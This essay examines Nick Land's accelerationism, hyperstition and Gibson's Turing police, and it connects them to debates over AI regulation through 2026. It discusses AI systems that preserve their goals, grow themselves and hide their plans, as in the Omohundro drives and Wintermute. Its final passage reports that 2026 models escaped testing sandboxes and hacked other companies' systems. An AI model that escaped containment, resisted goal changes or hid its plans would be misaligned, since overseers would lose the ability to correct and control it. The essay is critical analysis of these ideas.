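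"Alliance" is too kind a word, though, because Case works with poison sacs in his arteries and Corto never agreed to any of it. A theory that treats everyone in the operation as a component makes it hard to explain what was wrong with how Wintermute recruited them.

### Fictions that make themselves real

In the last chapter of his thesis, Fisher explains why a philosopher might engage with novels in this way. He argues that some fictions act on the world they describe. His example is *Toy Story*, a film about toys that audiences could buy in the shops after seeing it, so that the film and the toys advertised each other. He calls this hyperfiction, meaning fiction that makes itself real.

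The CCRU's own word was "hyperstition". The Orphan Drift Archive traces a definition to Land in the 1995 publication *Catacomic*. In that definition, a hyperstition is a piece of culture that makes itself real, works as a time-travelling device, intensifies coincidences and calls to the "Old Ones", the monsters of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. In *Hyperstition*, Carstens (2009) asked Land for a version that normal academics could understand. Land described a positive feedback circuit with culture as one of its components, and said that a hyperstition helps to cause what it describes, whereas a superstition is merely a false belief.

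If so, a novel is one of the causes of history, and theorists can study it like any other cause or create new ones. This was the reasoning behind theory-fiction. In the CCRU's *Lemurian Time War*, the novelist William Burroughs visits a private library in 1958 and finds a book that he will not write until 1987, in a copy made by a pirate some three centuries earlier. The theory of hyperstition comes from an informant, "William Kaye", whose story the CCRU calls extremely implausible. Kaye insists that he is not a postmodernist, since he doesn't believe that everything is equally unreal. He thinks some fictions have become more real than others, and that this difference is crucial. The piece is enjoyable, but its format lets the CCRU put forward a theory without having to defend it, since the group can refer any objection to Kaye.

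In his interview with Carstens, Land gives cyberspace as an example. The loop would work roughly like this. Gibson describes a shared world of data that excites readers, some of whom write software or have money to invest. Investors don't have to believe in the vision, only that enough other people will want it, so they fund firms that build networked products. The products make Gibson look like a prophet, which brings him more readers and the firms more money. Land claims only that the idea "contributed" to the investment, which is plausible. The novel supplied a name and some of the demand, but the network's beginnings are older than the book, and people got keyboards and flat screens instead of the world Gibson describes.

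A story's influence is also no evidence that it is true. The online magazine 421 gives the example of a bank run, in which a rumour of a run sends depositors to the bank and their withdrawals cause a real one. The magazine notes that this involves no loop in time, because the rumour comes before the run. The example can be extended to a rumour that the managers have stolen the money. The bank may well collapse, but its collapse wouldn't show that anyone stole anything.

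Land overlooks this distinction when he tells Carstens that treating Jerusalem as a holy city with a special destiny has made that claim true. Centuries of devotion and war have certainly made Jerusalem important, but they cannot have made it holy if holiness means that God chose it. Belief can make true only the parts of a claim that depend on what people do.

No one worked out which stories succeed, either. Land told Carstens that hyperstition operates under "favorable" circumstances whose nature needed further investigation, and twelve years later Martel (2021) introduced a dissertation as elaborating theories of the process "for the first time". Without such an account, it is easy to count Gibson's cyberspace as a success and forget his orbital resorts, which were never built. The novel might well persuade engineers to build something like Wintermute, or governments to set up something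 like the Turing police. Either would show that Gibson had influenced his readers, but it would not be evidence that his plot came from the future.

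## The Turing police in arguments over AI safety and regulation, 2011 to 2026

After leaving Warwick, Land dropped out of sight for some years and then reappeared in Shanghai. In 2011, Mackay and Brassier collected his 1990s essays in *Fanged Noumena*. D'Ancona writes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that every self-respecting "tech bro" now owns a well-thumbed copy. That is an exaggeration, but Land did find admirers among people who build and fund AI. He also found readers on the philosophical left, one of whom soon argued that events had refuted him.

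### Williams and the engine that ran dry

Alex Williams argued in *Escape Velocities* (2013) that Land's view of capitalism had made a kind of sense in the 1990s, when Soviet communism had collapsed and the internet was arriving. But the engine of endless innovation that Land saw in capitalism "has run dry", Williams wrote, and people could now hope for slightly better gadgets at best. He thought the new devices constrained people again, as Deleuze and Guattari had warned, by catering to the individual self, which Land had expected technology to dissolve.

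This has aged badly as a forecast about technology. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, report that the computing power used to train leading AI models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, so the growth was already under way when Williams wrote. Even at the slower rate, computing power would have doubled 22 times in the eleven years after his essay, a roughly four-million-fold increase.

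There is also some evidence, though not of a runaway, for the loop that Land described in "Meltdown", in which machine intelligence helps produce more of itself. In November 2026, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

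Williams also relayed a technical objection from the philosopher Reza Negarestani. Digital computers work in separate steps and round off what they measure, whereas natural processes are continuous, and in a complex system a tiny difference at the start can become a huge one later. Negarestani concluded that computation could not produce the runaway process Land imagined. The premise is true and is one reason long-range weather forecasts fail. But an AI doesn't have to model nature exactly to help design a better AI. Engineers now often deliberately use coarser rounding in neural networks, because it saves money and reduces performance only slightly.

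Williams's distinction between speed and acceleration holds up better. He accused Land of confusing the two, because capitalism may move fast while its goal, accumulating capital, never changes. The AI boom fits that description fairly well. Spike's *Nick Land November* describes AI companies investing in one another and turning to advertising for income, which is how internet companies made money before. Land was closer to right about the technology, but Williams may still be right that faster technology alone won't produce a different kind of society.

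### Effective accelerationism and Land's return

According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that had funded much of the early research on AI risk. O'Neill and colleagues list the main tenets of e/acc: everything good comes from growth, free markets are the best way to organise a technological society, human wants are infinite, and people should join intelligence and energy use in a positive feedback loop to drive both to infinity.

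The last tenet could have come from "Meltdown", but e/acc presents fast, unconstrained development as a way to solve the world's problems, and Land never said that people would benefit. In Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, an interview from October 2025, Land says that the acceleration "isn't progress" and calls it a kind of entropy with speed. The investor Marc Andreessen has nevertheless named him a "patron saint" of techno-optimism.

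Attention to Land grew sharply that autumn. On Tucker Carlson's talk show, the occult researcher Conrad Flynn said that Land believes AI developers are building the demons of the Book of Revelation. According to Spike, *Compact*, *Tablet* and the *Financial Times* ran long articles about him at around the same time. In February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Nick Land*, he first met Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants a chief executive to replace democratic government. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes the party for Land where they met, in a San Francisco mansion that reportedly belonged to the founder of the AI image company Midjourney. Land took questions there on Gnostic Calvinism and the inevitability of death.

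Land also has academic readers. Hurst (2026), in *Land Down Under*, reports on the Melbourne launch of Vincent Lê's book about Land's philosophy. Lê wrote most of the book in 2017 and 2018, well before Land became fashionable.

### Does intelligence have a goal of its own?

Land's main dispute with AI safety researchers is over the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Urbanomic's *Cultivating Intelligence* traces the idea to Norbert Wiener, who compared machines to the magic wishes in a horror story where a couple wish for money and receive it as an insurance payment for their son's death. Wiener warned that a machine set to win will win, and will disregard anything its makers forgot to put in the rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the thesis.

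Land argued against it mostly on his blog, Xenosystems, in the 2010s. He started from a point his opponents accept, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that AIs with very different goals would share certain "basic drives", because a machine must survive and obtain resources to achieve almost anything. According to d'Ancona, Land told a podcast that this soon leads to "maximisation of cognitive ability", since a cleverer machine can reach almost any goal more easily.

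He also argues that an AI that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one that uses it for something else, such as making paperclips. In his view, final goals in nature have only ever arisen when a useful means grew out of proportion. He concludes that intelligence will end up pursuing its own growth, and that any other purpose people install in it is a temporary restraint.

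The standard reply is that a drive can be useful for many goals without being a final goal. Nearly everyone wants money, whether to buy a boat or to build a hospital, but few people want it for its own sake. Likewise, an AI whose final goal is to make paperclips may spend years acquiring computers and improving its own intelligence, and still use all of it to make paperclips.

Competition supports Land's argument less than it seems to. Suppose one AI wants only to grow, while another wants paperclips but sees that it will make far more of them if it grows first. As long as both are growing, they do the same things, so competition cannot favour the first over the second. It does put impatient AIs at a disadvantage, though. If two AIs start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other keeps stopping to make paperclips and grows by 9, the first will be about two and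 a half times as large after a century. One drive on Omohundro's list also counts against Land. An AI will try to stop its goals from changing, because an AI that no longer wanted paperclips would make fewer of them.

His point about nature is better, because means can turn into ends. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and sex because these helped them leave descendants, and people now pursue both for their own sake, using sweeteners and contraception. But humans acquired many ends, including music and gossip, and few people put becoming more intelligent above all the others.

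The two sides are also partly addressing different questions. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, whereas Land is mostly predicting which minds will prevail, and he could be right about that even if the thesis is true. The rest of the disagreement is about value. Land regards attachment to anything other than intelligence as human prejudice, but even if intelligence will prevail, it doesn't follow that it ought to. He told Sobchak that the only agency people have left is "alignment", by which he meant listening to the process and cooperating with it. AI researchers use the same word for getting machines to do what people intend.

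If Land's prediction is correct, anyone who wants humans to survive has a stronger reason to police AI. Gibson's Turing police wouldn't need to settle the argument to enforce their law, because the law forbids an AI from improving itself whatever the motive.

### Who talks about Turing police

There seems to be no clear case of an opponent of AI safety work calling regulators "Turing cops", even though Land is popular with people who dislike regulation. The phrase is rare in arguments over AI policy, and the few writers who use it take it from Gibson and don't mention Land.

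They are not especially hostile to regulation either. ITPro's *Why Neuromancer's warnings could shape tomorrow's laws*, a column published shortly before the novel's fortieth anniversary in 2024, welcomed the European Union's AI law and noted that Europe still lacked "the Turing cops to enforce it". The blog Books, Bikes, Boomsticks discussed the novel alongside the extinction warning of 2023 and quoted Gibson. *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, a post on Wintermute, a blog named after an AI in the novel, considered a global Turing police for language models and asked who would monitor the police.

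Opponents of regulation use other images, perhaps because Gibson's police are right about what Wintermute is planning, which makes them an awkward insult. The investor Peter Thiel identifies the Antichrist with a world state that would regulate and stop new technologies, and Land himself speaks of "infinite government", according to d'Ancona. Others say that controlling AI would require a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the proposal it defends, Plan A, mainly covers specialised AI chips. A single H100, one of the advanced models, costs $40,000, so nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. Linking hundreds of cheap chips would be a poor way round the rule, because delays and memory limits waste much of their power.

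Critics of accelerationism quote Land for his views on humanity, not for his Turing cops. CounterPunch's *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026) presents him as a visible proponent of an ideology that "openly devalues human life". Evans (2025) describes accelerationism as a call to speed up technology and capital "beyond the human", and d'Ancona opens with Land's line that nothing human makes it out of the near future. D'Ancona also condemns Land's later writing on race, which rejects the equality of ethnic groups. The critics' account of Land's position on machines is fair, because he openly sided with the machines and has never withdrawn his support.

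The critics have a weaker case when they call Land a source of Silicon Valley's beliefs, because investors had reasons to dislike regulation that did not depend on his essay "Machinic Desire". Land told *Compact* that the influence ran "completely the other way", from technology to his writing. He has an interest in saying so, because he thinks that ideas arrive from outside the people who have them. But Third Bit's *Technofascism* (2026) points out that the technology industry already had a favourite reactionary in the 1990s, George Gilder, who celebrated entrepreneurs and thought feminism a catastrophe.

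Other stories are more familiar to people in the industry. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) gives the films *Terminator* and *Her* as examples of what AI developers joke about or refer to. He also argues that stories about AI shape what AI becomes, because language models learn from them. This is a simpler mechanism for hyperstition than any the CCRU proposed. A model that learns from accounts of Wintermute has one more example of an AI that conceals its plans and succeeds. Developers can also use this effect deliberately, and Finn notes that Anthropic has trained some models on stories in which AI assistants give sound advice.

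### The Registry and the laws of 2026

The technology writer Mark Pesce makes the fullest comparison between Gibson's police and present policy in *Turing Police* (2026). He says that on 12 June 2026 the American government placed export controls on Fable 5, a model Anthropic had already released commercially. He also says that the same week ended with a closed meeting at the G7, where the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind floated proposals for a US-led coalition to govern the most advanced models. Pesce sees the controls and the proposals as the two halves of the Turing Registry, with the enforcement arriving before the regulator.

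Export controls, which restrict who may have a model, only loosely resemble the Registry, which restricts what an AI may become. Pesce is more persuasive on why such controls might fail. He expects governments to sort models into unregulated, regulated and restricted tiers, and users to keep pushing models across the boundaries between them. A small model can perform like a much larger one inside a good "harness", the software that gives a model tools and runs it repeatedly. A service called Fusion combined Fable 5 with another company's model, GPT-5.5, and scored better than Fable 5 alone.

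Pesce does not make the connection, but this resembles Wintermute's merger with the AI Neuromancer. It also supports Fisher's suggestion that the Registry tracks the wrong thing, because if a model's ability depends on what people attach to it, an entry for the model alone won't show how capable it is. Pesce fears that governments will respond by vetting nearly every application of AI, at a cost that could exceed the savings from using it.

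Existing registers are much more limited than Gibson's. The European Union requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that this register records a system's existence and its provider, but does not restrict what the system does while running, and probably misses most AI agents. New York's scheme registers the companies that develop frontier models. The proposal in *AI Model Registries* (2024) would go further by giving governments a basis for licences, audits and limits on who may use a dangerous model, though the paper says it does not aim to encourage excessive regulation.

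*Law at the Speed of AI* also proposes a register that would tie each AI agent to an identified legal person and to documents stating what the agent may do. The system would block any act outside that authority or refer it to someone. The Flatline noticed how hard it is to tell the parent company's moves from the AI's own, and the register addresses that difficulty. It would fail if the AI could alter it, as Gibson's merged AI does.

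The closest match to Gibson's law is a proposal to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, posted "Ban RSI" in November 2026, the day after METR published its estimate. He then said a narrow bill on the subject should be a priority in the next Congress. Less than three years before Casar's post, the ITPro column had called it unlikely that "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence", the charge against Case, would ever be a crime.

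Asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced in September and which has not become law. According to Reason, the bill lists six traits that could lead to superintelligence, starting with the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations. The bill is stricter in this respect than the law in Gibson's novel, where the Turing police punish attempts at self-improvement, because it would ban a system just for being able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

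Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw products already in use, because its sponsors say in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Supporters of a ban think waiting is more dangerous. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act before another warning shot.

If the sponsors are right about today's models, the ability their bill forbids existed before the bill did. That also gives some support to Land, who writes in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that accelerationism predicts people will be too slow to deal with it coherently. But a late law can still work. Governments banned leaded petrol after decades of sales, and the oil companies obeyed.

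AI companies are also easier to find than Gibson's conspirators. Case and Molly augment Wintermute in secret, whereas Anthropic's staff use AI to build better AI as part of their ordinary work, and METR measures the results. Land argued that policing favours machines that hide, but a ban on this work would apply to firms with offices, shareholders and public products. They could move abroad or conceal some research, though neither would be easy for a company that needs huge data centres.

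The comparison with the Turing police also fails here, because the laws and proposals of 2026 bind companies and users. None of them provides for sending agents after a machine, putting an AI on trial or installing a device that would destroy it. In Gibson's novel, every AI could have a shotgun to its forehead because each had a known mainframe, but as the ITPro column observes, present models run across many data centres, and people can download some of them to a laptop.

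A fugitive machine is no longer purely fictional, however. Finn refers to revelations in 2026 that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped their secure testing environments and hacked into other companies' systems. The authorities could punish the company responsible under a law that binds developers, but somebody would still have to find the model and shut down every copy. None of these measures assigns that work to an agency like the Turing police.
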